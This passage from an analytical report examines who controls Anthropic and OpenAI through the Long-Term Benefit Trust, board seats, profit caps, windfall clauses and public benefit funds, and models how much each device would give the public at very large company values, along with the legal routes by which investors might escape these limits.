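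The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. After that, someone who bought most of the Class A stock would probably need several years to replace the directors elected by the general vote, and the Trust's four directors would still be on the board.

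Class T stock has no expiry date, so the Trust should become the most powerful body at Anthropic when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects this too, but thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its current members fit that description fairly well. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organization, Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was an original trustee but left in April 2024.

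Amazon and Google have much less formal influence over Anthropic than their investments would normally give them. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding stock after the listing and Google held 13.4%, not counting extra shares the underwriters could buy. Both companies hold Class N shares, which generally gain votes only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

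### One seat that the Trust can't fill alone

The Trust needs extra approval for one of its four seats. If it elects someone to this "designated" seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and refer it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The employees probably vote through their Class E shares, which the founders don't hold.

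Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the Trust. Nasdaq normally expects members of such a committee to be independent directors, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect most of its board, so Amodei can serve.

In a serious conflict, the Trust can be sure of choosing only three directors, the same number as the founders. Employees may then decide who gets the seventh seat. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which is true for this seat and therefore for the board's majority. According to 凤凰网, though, the committee can only contest the Trust's choice, not put its own candidate in the seat.

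There is a reasonable case for giving employees this role, since they know the company's models better than part-time trustees do and could stop the trustees from installing someone unsuitable. But many also own a great deal of Anthropic stock, so they would have their own money at stake when voting on a director who wants to delay a lucrative model. OpenAI's staff had a similar financial interest in November 2023, when they sided with their chief executive against the board.

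### Could stockholders override the trustees?

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could agree on one with the directors, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power, on the theory that Anthropic would by then have more experience with the arrangement and more would depend on it.

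Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave a percentage for the required stockholder vote, which the 2024 charter called the "Transfer Approval Threshold". AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, found that changing the Class T provisions also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, four directors would have had to agree, including at least two of the Trust's three. A full board of seven would require six, including at least three of the Trust's four.

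This is much stronger protection than Anthropic's public description implied, since the company had mentioned only a stockholder vote. AI Lab Watch suspected that the description referred to the trust agreement, a separate document that sets the rules for the trustees. In October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops examined the latest charter, which allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and a supermajority of several classes of stockholders consented. Since the charter gave other stockholders no way to override the Trust, loops also inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

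If an override in the trust agreement let stockholders rewrite it, they might replace the trustees or restrict how they vote. Strong protections in the charter would then be of little help, because the Class T share would be unchanged and would still elect four directors.

It is unclear whether the override remained in force after the November listing, or what percentage it would now require. There is some evidence that Anthropic kept a way to end the arrangement, because its S-1 includes rules for what happens if the Class T stock ceases to exist. According to KSL, the company's stated aim was to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But those rules might apply only if the Trust agreed to give up the share.

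If the override did survive, its effect depends on how it counts votes. If it requires 75% of the general vote, outside investors could not reach the threshold without the founders' 50.1% unless the founders were deadlocked, and the founders would need about half of the Class A votes. If it counts all shares equally, including Class N, Amazon and Google would together have about 28%, enough to block a 75% vote but far too little to win one.

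### The dispute over whether the Trust is powerless

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It added that the stockholders' power to override the Trust could keep the trustees in line even if it was never used, because the trustees would know that stockholders could take away their powers. It also argued that Anthropic was probably hiding something by keeping the Trust agreement secret, since publishing it would do the company little harm.

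One reader replied that the terms might instead be secret because the trustees' rights were strong, and publishing them could frighten investors who had just watched OpenAI's board fire its chief executive. This is plausible, though large investors would presumably have read the terms before investing billions of dollars.

Another reader objected to the word "powerless", arguing that a trust that only an unusually large majority can overrule still has power, as does a president whose vetoes Congress can override. This reader would have called the Trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from overriding their financial interests, for example by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another commenter thought people should probably give the Trust more than a 10% chance of being powerless, though part of the disagreement was about the word. One commenter compared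 the Trust to OpenAI's board in 2023, which fired Sam Altman but could not prevent his return.

AI Lab Watch also worried about a clause that lets Anthropic, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, "enforce" the Trust. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, so someone else needs the right to sue. AI Lab Watch later heard from an independent source that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the Trust's rules, but had not confirmed this. It also tentatively came to consider the charter's threshold for changing the Trust reasonable. Still, the clause lets the company and its investors take the trustees to court, while a member of the public who thought the trustees too lenient apparently could not.

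The complaint about slow appointments has proved more accurate. Jason Matheny, one of the first five trustees, left in December 2023, and when AI Lab Watch examined the charter in 2024, the Trust had not replaced him or Christiano and a director's seat was also empty. The Trust later took 17 months to fill its board majority, lost it within weeks, and left the seat open for at least five months while Anthropic prepared for the largest public offering on record. If the Trust wanted to use its power, it had good reason to move faster.

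The Trust is also less independent of the company than the lack of a financial stake suggests. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was joining the Trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly as a trustee. But a trustee who might want a well-paid job at Anthropic has a reason not to antagonize its executives, and the public accounts of the Trust mention no waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for the company.

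Anthropic called the Trust an experiment in 2023 and wrote that the company was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". The override was supposed to protect the company if the experiment went wrong. That is a sensible concern, because trustees who pick their own successors could become careless or pursue some private cause, and they now elect most of the board of a company worth more than $1 trillion. AI Lab Watch accepted that someone should perhaps have power over the Trust, but objected mainly that outsiders couldn't see who had that power or how much they had.

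According to the prospectus, the Trust has a legal right to four of the seven board seats, and ordinary investors can't take it away by winning a general vote. Zinner reports that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee, and that trustees can serve any number of one-year terms. AI Lab Watch's concern that Amazon and Google might control enough votes to remove the Trust now looks weaker, since their Class N shares have no general vote.

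According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the S-1 prospectus states that the Trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise executives and choose directors, but the directors make the decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can stop company decisions, but it can do so only indirectly, through these powers.

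The Trust has therefore had some power since the listing, but less in practice than the phrase "elects a majority of the board" suggests. The trustees are not known to have removed a director or elected one against the company's wishes, so their power to do so is untested.

### If the directors delay a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that should earn billions of dollars, but its tests suggest that criminals could use the model to attack power grids. Three directors want to release it, but the four chosen by the Trust want to spend six months on better safeguards.

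The board might never get to vote on releasing a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus did not make clear who has the final say, and Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, had not seen an explicit rule that leaves the decision to the board. If executives treated the release as an ordinary business decision, the directors would have to step in on their own initiative. The board has a safety and risk committee to watch for such cases. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official who also appears to hold one of the Trust's seats.

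If the board does vote, the delay passes four to three. If the delay took $100 billion off the value of Anthropic's outstanding stock, Amazon would lose about $14.6 billion, Google $13.4 billion and the founders together roughly $10 billion, while the trustees would lose nothing.

Public stockholders could sell their shares or propose a resolution against the delay, but the resolution could not pass without the founders' support. They have no vote on the Trust's four directors. Stockholders with enough stock could sue, but they would very probably lose if the directors were well informed and had no personal interest in the outcome.

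Amazon and Google could not vote against the delay either, but they also supply Anthropic with computing power. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. According to Zinner, $10 billion of Google's financing was still available after the listing, subject to conditions. A six-month delay might therefore cost Anthropic funding as well as sales. Zinner adds that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

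The founders could object more effectively. They can't remove the Trust's directors, but they need to persuade only one of them to change sides. If that director held the designated seat, the board would vote four to three for release. The trustees could try to replace the director, but the nominating committee could refuse and send the matter to the employees, whose vote could then determine the safety decision.

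If the founders supported the delay, others could do very little through formal channels to stop it, because the founders and the Trust together choose every director and no outside investor could outvote them. Anthropic is therefore well protected against impatient stockholders as long as its founders want to be cautious. The Trust matters most when the founders don't want to be cautious, which is also when its control of its fourth seat is least certain.

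A single empty seat could change the result, because with only three Trust directors present, the vote on the delay would be tied, and a motion to delay normally fails on a tie. If Dario Amodei, as chief executive, still has the power to break ties, he would decide.

If all seven directors voted to release the model and the trustees thought this was reckless, the trustees could not halt the release, whereas OpenAI's safety committee could halt one at OpenAI. The trustees could object in public, perhaps in the closing commentary they contribute to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) and its successors. They could also replace three directors at once and try to replace the fourth, but customers might already be using the model by the time a new majority met.

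## How much each device would move at extreme company values

If every device stays in force and nobody finds a way around it, a profit cap could give the public almost all of a company's value, while a trust that only elects directors might never distribute any money. The public's share depends on how much the company is worth, when it reaches that value, and whether it ever pays the money out.

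### Companies worth $2 trillion, $20 trillion and $200 trillion

The lowest of these values is close to current valuations. At about $120 a share in early December 2026, Anthropic was worth roughly $2.2 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. Deutscher put OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November. A value of $20 trillion would be 16 times that OpenAI figure, and $200 trillion would be 160 times.

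The world produces about $128 trillion of goods and services a year. It is better to compare that figure with a company's yearly profit than with its value, which is a price for all its future profits. If a company is worth 25 times its annual profit before tax, the three companies would earn $80 billion, $800 billion and $8 trillion a year, or about 0.06%, 0.6% and 6% of world output.

The ratio of 25 is an assumption, and leading AI companies are far above it today. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate it makes about $7.4 billion of profit a year, so the company is worth roughly 300 times its annual profit. Investors pay that much only because they expect profits to grow very fast. A company already worth $20 trillion or $200 trillion would probably have less growth ahead of it, so a lower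 ratio is more reasonable.

### The comparison

The table below rests on these assumptions:

- The company reaches each value in October 2040, when the Foundation warrant expires. A buyer then pays that price in cash, and the owners divide it.
- The capped claims start at $275 billion, the total for OpenAI given in court. Nobody has received anything before the sale, and nobody holds uncapped shares.
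- Under the rising cap, every ceiling has gone up by 20% each January since 2025, which brings the total to $5.1 trillion.
- The OpenAI Foundation still has 26% of the shares, although its stake has probably fallen to about 22%.
- The warrant covers between 5% and 14% of the company, the range suggested by the $26.8 billion of share rights in the tax filing that Slashdot describes. It pays out its gain in shares.
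- Anthropic's board grants the Public Benefit Fund the full 2% at every step, starting from a company value of $1.5 trillion, and issues no shares to anyone else.
- The company under the windfall clause stays in business instead of being sold, and earns the same profit every year. If it owes 10% of its profit each year, the table counts that as 10% of its value.
- World output stays at $128 trillion. The figures ignore taxes and inflation.

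| Device | Company worth $2 trillion | Company worth $20 trillion | Company worth $200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 86% ($1.7 trillion) | 98.6% ($19.7 trillion) | 99.9% ($199.7 trillion) |
| Cap rising 20% a year | nothing | 75% ($14.9 trillion) | 97% ($195 trillion) |
| Flat 26% stake | 26% ($520 billion) | 26% ($5.2 trillion) | 26% ($52 trillion) |
| 26% stake with the warrant | 26% ($520 billion) | 29–33% ($5.7–6.6 trillion) | 29–35% ($59–70 trillion) |
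| Public Benefit Fund, at most | 5% ($100 billion) | 16% ($3.1 trillion) | 24% ($47 trillion) |
| Windfall clause | nothing | 0.8% ($170 billion) | 17% ($34 trillion) |
| Control alone | nothing guaranteed | nothing guaranteed | nothing guaranteed |

The fixed cap moves the most money at every value because it limits investors to a fixed sum instead of a percentage. Their $275 billion is 14% of a $2 trillion company but only 0.14% of a $200 trillion one. At the highest value, the fixed cap would give the public $148 trillion more than the flat stake, a difference larger than the world's annual output.

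A flat stake is the same share of a company whatever the company is worth. As Taylor wrote, the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth, but private owners' wealth grows just as fast, so they would still own 74% of a $200 trillion company. The warrant would reduce that to between 65% and 71%.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Mowshowitz argued a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. Under the fixed cap, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth more than half of the company at any company value above $550 billion. If all the caps had kept rising, the claim would have been worth more than half in 2040 only at company values above about $10 trillion.

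The Public Benefit Fund's share grows slowly because a tenfold rise in the share price adds only five or six steps. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, the fund would not yet have reached the first step. Even if the board granted every step, the fund would pass 26% only when Anthropic was worth around $370 trillion.

The windfall clause would raise little money until profits are enormous. The $20 trillion company would owe $6.7 billion a year, and the $200 trillion company would owe about $1.36 trillion on its $8 trillion profit. US corporate tax, at the ordinary 21% rate, would take up to $1.7 trillion of that same profit. Because of its brackets, the clause could never take more than about 47% of a company's profit, even if the company earned all of world output.

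The clause is also the only device in the table that depends directly on the ratio of value to profit:

| Company value divided by yearly profit | Share owed at $20 trillion | Share owed at $200 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8% | 30% |
| 25 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 300, roughly Anthropic's ratio now | nothing | 0.8% |

The top right figure requires a profit of $20 trillion, or 16% of today's world output. *The Windfall Clause* says it is hard to imagine any company exceeding even 10%. At a 20% profit margin, a company above that level would take in at least half of all the revenue in the world. AI that made one company so profitable would probably also enlarge the economy, which would lower the share owed. If world output doubled, the $200 trillion company would owe 14% of its profit instead of 17%.

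Nonprofit control alone includes no formula for calculating a payment from company value. It can still affect the amounts in the other rows, because directors usually decide whether a company pays anything out.

### The date matters most for a rising cap

The zero for the rising cap at $2 trillion results from the sale date. If someone had bought OpenAI for $2 trillion at the end of 2026, the ceilings would have totaled at most $396 billion and the nonprofit would have received 80% of the price. The ceilings would pass $2 trillion in January 2035, $20 trillion in January 2048 and $200 trillion in January 2061. After each date, a sale at the corresponding price would leave no residual for the nonprofit.

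If OpenAI's value grew by only 10% a year from $1.25 trillion, the ceilings would overtake it in January 2039.

The nonprofit would receive a larger share if only Microsoft's 2023 ceiling rises, which is the only increase the court ruling mentions. It would then receive 34% of $2 trillion in 2040, 93% of $20 trillion and 99% of $200 trillion. The uncertainty about the contract makes a large difference to the nonprofit's share at $2 trillion but very little at $200 trillion.

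### Value that nobody pays out

A sale for $20 trillion in cash is hard to picture, since few buyers could raise the money. A company that large would more likely stay independent and reinvest its profits or pay dividends.

If the company reinvested all its profit, neither the nonprofit nor the investors would receive anything under either a fixed or a rising cap. If it paid out its whole profit of $800 billion a year, investors would collect the $275 billion allowed by the fixed cap in about four months, and the nonprofit would receive everything after that. Under the rising cap, investors' ceilings would total $5.1 trillion in October 2040 and increase by another $1 trillion the following January, which is more than a full year's profit. Investors would never reach those ceilings unless profits grew by more than 20% a year, so the nonprofit would receive almost nothing from dividends, even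 though the same cap would give it 75% in a sale.

The $200 trillion company's $8 trillion of annual profit would bring investors to their ceilings within a year, and the nonprofit would then collect most of the dividends for about a decade. But if profit stayed at $8 trillion, the 20% increase in January 2053 would add about $9 trillion to the ceilings, and investors would again receive all the dividends. If the 20% increase applied only to the unpaid part of the ceilings, the $200 trillion company would pay off its investors permanently in the first year, but the $20 trillion company's payments would still never catch up with its ceilings.

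A nonprofit that controls a company with a rising cap therefore has good reason to pay off its investors early. At the end of 2026, paying every investor up to its full cap would have cost less than a third of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value. OpenAI didn't have the cash, but it might have raised some by selling uncapped shares. Microsoft could have vetoed the payout, and might have preferred to wait for a higher cap.

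A charity can raise money by selling its shares instead of relying on dividends, but the amounts in the table would be very hard to sell. Anthropic's public offering, the largest on record, raised about $81 billion before the underwriters bought extra shares, according to Zinner. If the Foundation sold that much every month, it would need more than five years to sell a $5.2 trillion stake. Heavy selling would also push the share price down. Anthropic's final prospectus lists such a drop as a risk to investors if charities sell the stock its founders have promised to give away, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report.

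An advantage of the windfall clause is that it requires the company to pay cash whenever it makes a large enough profit, even if the directors declare no dividend and nobody wants to buy shares.

### Selling before the company reaches its peak

An early investor may sell long before the company is worth $20 trillion. The sale's effect on a profit cap depends on whether the cap stays with the shares or resets for the buyer.

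Tern's early investor holds 20% of the company and can receive at most $10 billion. When Tern is worth $40 billion, the investor sells its stake for, say, $7 billion, which is less than the $8 billion an ordinary 20% stake would fetch because the buyer wants a discount for the cap. Tern later sells for $1 trillion, and 20% of that is $200 billion.

If the old limit stays with the shares, the buyer receives $10 billion and the nonprofit $190 billion, the same amount it would have received without the early sale. But if the buyer gets a new cap of 20 times the price it paid, its limit is $140 billion and the nonprofit receives $60 billion. The new cap would take effect only above a company value of $700 billion, compared with $50 billion for the old one, so a few such sales could make a cap irrelevant even if no one removes it.

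It is unclear which rule applied when venture firms bought units from OpenAI's employees. A limit on each share is the safer design. *The Windfall Clause* considers capping the total dividends each share can earn and having the company give away the rest. It notes a practical drawback: some shareholders would eventually hold shares that could never pay them anything more.

A nonprofit that holds stock for the public can also sell it too early. Every dollar of stock that the OpenAI Foundation sells while OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion would be worth $16 if the company later reached $20 trillion, ignoring dilution. If the Foundation funded its whole $25 billion commitment by selling at the lower valuation, it would give up stock later worth $400 billion. That could still be the right decision, because $25 billion spent on preventing a disaster may do more good than $400 billion spent after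 it.

### New shares

The fixed cap gives the nonprofit nearly everything only if every investor accepts it, and OpenAI's recent investors wanted uncapped shares. If OpenAI had kept the old caps but sold uncapped shares to everyone who has invested since October 2024, these newer investors would now own about 30% of the company, and the nonprofit's share could never rise above about 70%. The nonprofit would have 57% at a company value of $2 trillion and 69% at $20 trillion. Each new funding round would lower the 70% limit, though it would remain far above 26%.

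Dilution affects a flat stake in the same way. The March 2026 round reduced the Foundation's stake by about a seventh. Five more rounds of that relative size would take it from 22% to about 10%, which is $2 trillion of a $20 trillion company instead of the table's $5.2 trillion. The warrant would also pay out less. If OpenAI had doubled its number of shares by 2040, a $20 trillion valuation would mean a share price twenty times the starting price instead of forty, and the warrant would pay out half of the shares it covers instead of three-quarters.

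Anthropic will probably also need a lot of new money. Zinner puts the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic sold shares at its present valuation to pay for half of that, the Public Benefit Fund's initial stake would fall from 4.7% to about 3.9%. It could also pay from revenue or borrow, neither of which would dilute existing shareholders.

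But the money raised may be worth the dilution. A charity with 10% of a company that reaches $20 trillion is much better off than one with 26% of a company that ran out of money at $2 trillion. The table is misleading if it suggests that a company would reach the same value under every device.

### Donors who hold AI shares

Some people own shares in AI companies to raise money they intend to give away. One reason to choose these shares is mission hedging, which means holding investments that pay most when the cause most needs money. For example, a charity worried about climate change might buy oil stocks because oil companies would do well if emissions stayed high. Similarly, a donor worried about rapid AI progress might buy shares in an AI company, which would make the donor rich if progress were fast and the work became urgent. The shares would do badly if progress were slow, but there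 would then be more time to prepare.

A profit cap removes most of a donor's gain in the case the donor was preparing for. Suppose a donor invests $10 million in an AI company valued at $10 billion and so owns 0.1% of it. The donor thinks there is a 10% chance that fast progress will make the company worth $20 trillion, and that otherwise it will be worth $100 billion. The donor also expects each dollar to do three times as much good if progress is fast.

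Without a cap, the donor would have $20 billion to give if progress is fast and $100 million if it is slow. If each dollar in the fast case counts three times, the average is about $6.1 billion. A cap of 100 times the investment would reduce the fast case to $1 billion and the average to $390 million. The cap removes about 94% of the investment's charitable value, measured by what the donor can give.

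The other devices would reduce the value of the donor's stake much less. If the company reached $20 trillion, the donor would still have $19.8 billion under the windfall clause and $16.9 billion under the Public Benefit Fund's formula. If the company had created new shares to give a foundation 26%, the donor would have $14.8 billion.

However, under the cap the other $19 billion goes to the nonprofit. The donor's cause loses only if the nonprofit spends that money less well than the donor would have, and gains if it spends the money better. If the nonprofit does half as much good per dollar, the $20 billion does as much good as $10.5 billion spent by the donor.

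The cap also takes the excess from all the other investors, most of whom would not have given it away. Suppose that donors own 5% of the capped shares and the remaining investors would spend their gains on themselves. Without the cap, $5 of every $100 above the limit would go to good causes. With it, the nonprofit gets the full $100, and it only has to do as much good with that $100 as the donors would have done with $5. More generally, if *d* is the donors' share of the excess and *r* is how much good the nonprofit does per dollar compared with the donors, the cap does more good when:

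*r* > *d*

That bar is low at most companies but higher at Anthropic, where founders' and employees' pledges and the company's match come to about 13% of the shares. If everyone kept those promises, a nonprofit that collected the excess under a cap would have to do at least 13% as much good per dollar as the donors would for the cap to do as much good overall.

Almost any honest recipient would be acceptable if the money were going to cash aid. At a $20 trillion company, the fixed cap would move $19.7 trillion, enough to give everyone on Earth about $2,400. A donor who wants to fund AI safety research might have more doubts about the recipient, because that field could hardly absorb trillions of dollars and a poor choice of projects would waste the first few billion, which matter most.

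The donor may also want to pay for work that the recipient would avoid. A foundation that controls an AI company has a conflict of interest in funding that company's critics. Anthropic's fund has ruled out lobbying, so it would be no substitute for a donor who thinks new laws are the priority. The fund will give away Anthropic shares. 日本時事新聞 reports that once the fund has its own rules, its first managers will be three of the company's founders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark) and Neil Shah, who chairs the Trust.

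Company-led giving can also serve the company. Fortune (2026) describes an Anthropic program that pays fellows to work at nonprofits and gives each host organization $10,000 and free Claude credits. The program may do a lot of good, but a donor with no stake in Claude's success might have spent the money differently.

Caps conflict less with donors' aims if donations are most useful early. The donor with the $10 million investment reaches the cap when the company is worth $1 trillion, and until then would receive as much in a sale of the company as an uncapped investor. If safety spending is most useful before AI becomes powerful enough to support a $20 trillion company, the money the donor loses to the cap would have done little for safety. But getting the money early is difficult, because a buyer would pay less for capped shares as the company's value approached the limit.

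A donor who expects the best opportunities to come late can hold uncapped shares in other companies that would gain from fast AI progress, such as chipmakers and cloud providers. These shares are a less exact hedge, since an AI company might prosper while competition erodes its suppliers' profits. But the donor would keep the whole gain on them, and the capped company's excess would still go to the nonprofit.

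## Can investors remove or get around the limits?

The sums above assume that every limit stays in force, but OpenAI's cap lasted only six and a half years. Its removal may seem odd, because removing a cap creates no money by itself. Suppose an investor's cap is $1 billion, and without it the investor would expect to receive $3 billion. The investor would pay up to $2 billion to remove the cap. But the nonprofit that collects the excess would lose exactly $2 billion and should refuse anything less, so no price would leave both better off.

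### Why a nonprofit might agree anyway

The two sides may expect different returns. If the nonprofit thinks the uncapped stake would bring in only $1.5 billion, it will accept any price above $500 million for its claim. The investor still expects $3 billion and will pay more than that. They can then agree on a price at which both expect to gain, although one of them will be wrong.

A need for new money can make the deal worthwhile for both sides. Suppose the investor's stake would be worth $1.5 billion without more funding, with $1 billion going to the investor and $500 million to the nonprofit. With the funding, the stake would be worth $3 billion, but the funding is available only if the cap is removed. The deal would then add $1.5 billion in value, and any payment to the nonprofit between $500 million and $2 billion would leave both sides better off.

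Where the payment falls in that range depends on who bargains better, and nonprofits have reasons not to bargain hard. Their directors don't keep the money, so they lose nothing personally by accepting too little. At OpenAI, the directors also oversaw the company that needed the funding.

New investors can ask for uncapped shares, so the pressure to lift existing caps comes mainly from earlier investors who can block new funding, as Microsoft could.

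Ordinary shares can also make funding cheaper, but only part of the price difference is a real saving. Investors pay less for capped shares partly because some of their gains go to the nonprofit, and removing the cap takes that value away from the nonprofit. The real saving is any further discount investors demand because capped shares are hard to understand or resell. If that discount were 5%, a company selling $100 billion of shares would save about $5 billion by dropping the cap. That could justify a modest concession by the nonprofit, but not one worth hundreds of billions.

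Good intentions don't protect a nonprofit from this pressure. Weiss imagines a startup whose controllers care only about society's welfare. A safety feature would add 10 points to the social value of the startup's product, but its only investor threatens to cut off all funding unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. Closing the startup would have a value of zero.

| Product's value without the feature | Value with the feature | What the controllers do under the threat | What society loses |
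|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | close the startup | nothing |
| −5 | 5 | close the startup | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | release the product without the feature | 10 |

The threat does the most damage when the product is already useful, because the controllers would rather release a flawed product than nothing. Weiss concludes that only "fundamentalists" about safety could resist it completely, and that they would do harm in other ways.

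The example assumes that the controllers believe the threat. An investor who closes a startup also loses its own stake, so controllers with another source of money could reasonably refuse to give in. Venture investors reduce their risk by investing in stages. A startup needs them more as its cash runs out, and if they stop investing, other investors suspect that something is wrong.

### Routes of escape

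**Changing the charter.** OpenAI and Anthropic cannot amend most of their limits without someone's consent, but a company may be able to avoid a consent requirement through a merger. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware court let a merger replace a class of preferred stock without the holders' separate approval, although the charter gave them a vote on harmful amendments. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred holders a vote because their charter expressly covered changes made through a merger. Whether a limit survives a merger can therefore depend on whether the charter expressly extends the consent requirement to mergers.

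A Delaware company can usually move to another state if its board and the holders of a majority of its voting stock agree. Tesla moved to Texas in 2024, months after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. A move could put directors under weaker rules, but it would not cancel existing contracts, so a profit cap or windfall clause would still bind the company. A charity would also still have to use its assets for the purposes for which it holds them. Moving abroad could bring large tax bills. OpenAI promised California's attorney general in 2025 that it would stay in California.

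An investor that also supplies the company can get around its cap by charging more. Suppose an investor has reached its cap and also rents computers to the company for $20 billion a year. If it raises the price by 10%, it receives an extra $2 billion a year that doesn't count toward the cap. The company's profit falls by the same amount, and the nonprofit bears the loss. Directors can compare the contract with market prices, but that is difficult when only a few suppliers can provide enough computing power.

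A large partner can also take a company's business by hiring its staff and licensing its technology. The limit remains legally valid, but the company it applies to no longer earns much. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023, which could have had this effect.

**Replacing the people in control** can get around a limit without changing it. New directors can hold the same powers as the old ones and choose not to use them. An owner can also rewrite the rules on who may serve, as the new owner of Ben & Jerry's did in 2025.

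### Who can enforce each limit

A limit on paper does little if nobody who wants to enforce it has the right to sue.

| Device | Who can go to court | Who can agree to end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's old profit cap | the nonprofit, or an attorney general on the charity's behalf | the nonprofit's directors, if the attorneys general did not object |
| The OpenAI Foundation's control | the Foundation, or an attorney general | the Foundation's directors, after notifying California |
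| A public benefit corporation's balancing duty | stockholders with a large enough stake | stockholders, usually by a majority of the votes |
| Anthropic's Trust | Anthropic, and some long-standing groups of its stockholders | the trustees and stockholders together, and perhaps a supermajority of stockholders alone |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | probably only stockholders | Anthropic's board, under the terms disclosed so far |
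| A windfall clause | the distributor | the company and the distributor |
| The Anthropic founders' pledges | nobody, until they transfer the shares | each founder |

In the table, only attorneys general represent the public. Those in California and Delaware are elected and have many other duties. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) doubt that these officials will have the determination, resources or political influence to supervise OpenAI well.

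An attorney general can be a strong check on a nonprofit when voters care about the outcome. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey planned to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, won a court order against the sale, and the trustees dropped the plan. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion. Local jobs were at stake at Hershey, but the people who would benefit from OpenAI's mission live all over the world and mostly can't vote in California or Delaware.

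Going public has made it much easier for stockholders to sue Anthropic. OpenAI is still private, so stockholders need 2% of its shares, or about $25 billion worth at its November valuation, to sue over its directors' balancing duty. At Anthropic, they now need only $2 million worth, which was about 17,000 shares in early December. A wealthy critic could buy that many to argue that the directors had neglected the mission, but would probably lose because courts defer so much to directors. Fried and Reiter note that even if OpenAI's directors lost such a case, they would not have to pay damages unless they had a conflict of interest.

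Donors have the weakest position. Delaware doesn't let them sue a charity's directors for breach of duty, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit tested another way a donor might enforce the OpenAI nonprofit's purpose. Musk, who had given the nonprofit $38 million, argued that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026).

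Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a similar one in federal court in August. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and to remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from their positions. He also sought damages, which The Decoder put at $134 billion and Capital Brief at more than $180 billion. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal.

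The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The nine jurors, whose role was only advisory, deliberated for two hours, according to OPB. They found unanimously that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of by 2021, so the three-year limit had expired before he sued. The judge accepted their finding and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

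The jury never considered whether anyone had breached a charitable trust. Musk said he would appeal to the federal Ninth Circuit court, but there appears to be no ruling on an appeal yet. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* expects the appeal to depend on a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person should have realized that OpenAI had changed. It also argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's commitments.

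The time limit for suing favors whatever a company has already been doing for several years. This is a particular problem when a company gradually weakens its limits on returns. A donor who sues after the first small change may be unable to show serious harm, but by the time there is a clear breach it may be too late to sue. The time limit also helps preserve some commitments, since a shareholder who waited until a windfall arrived would probably be too late to challenge a windfall clause.

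Musk also runs a competing AI company, so he was an unusual defender of a charity. Few ordinary donors could have paid for the case.

### Mission guardians at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter studied what happens when people whom investors can't remove decide how much profit to give up for a mission. They call these people "mission guardians". They found only three companies that had combined mission guardians with outside investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

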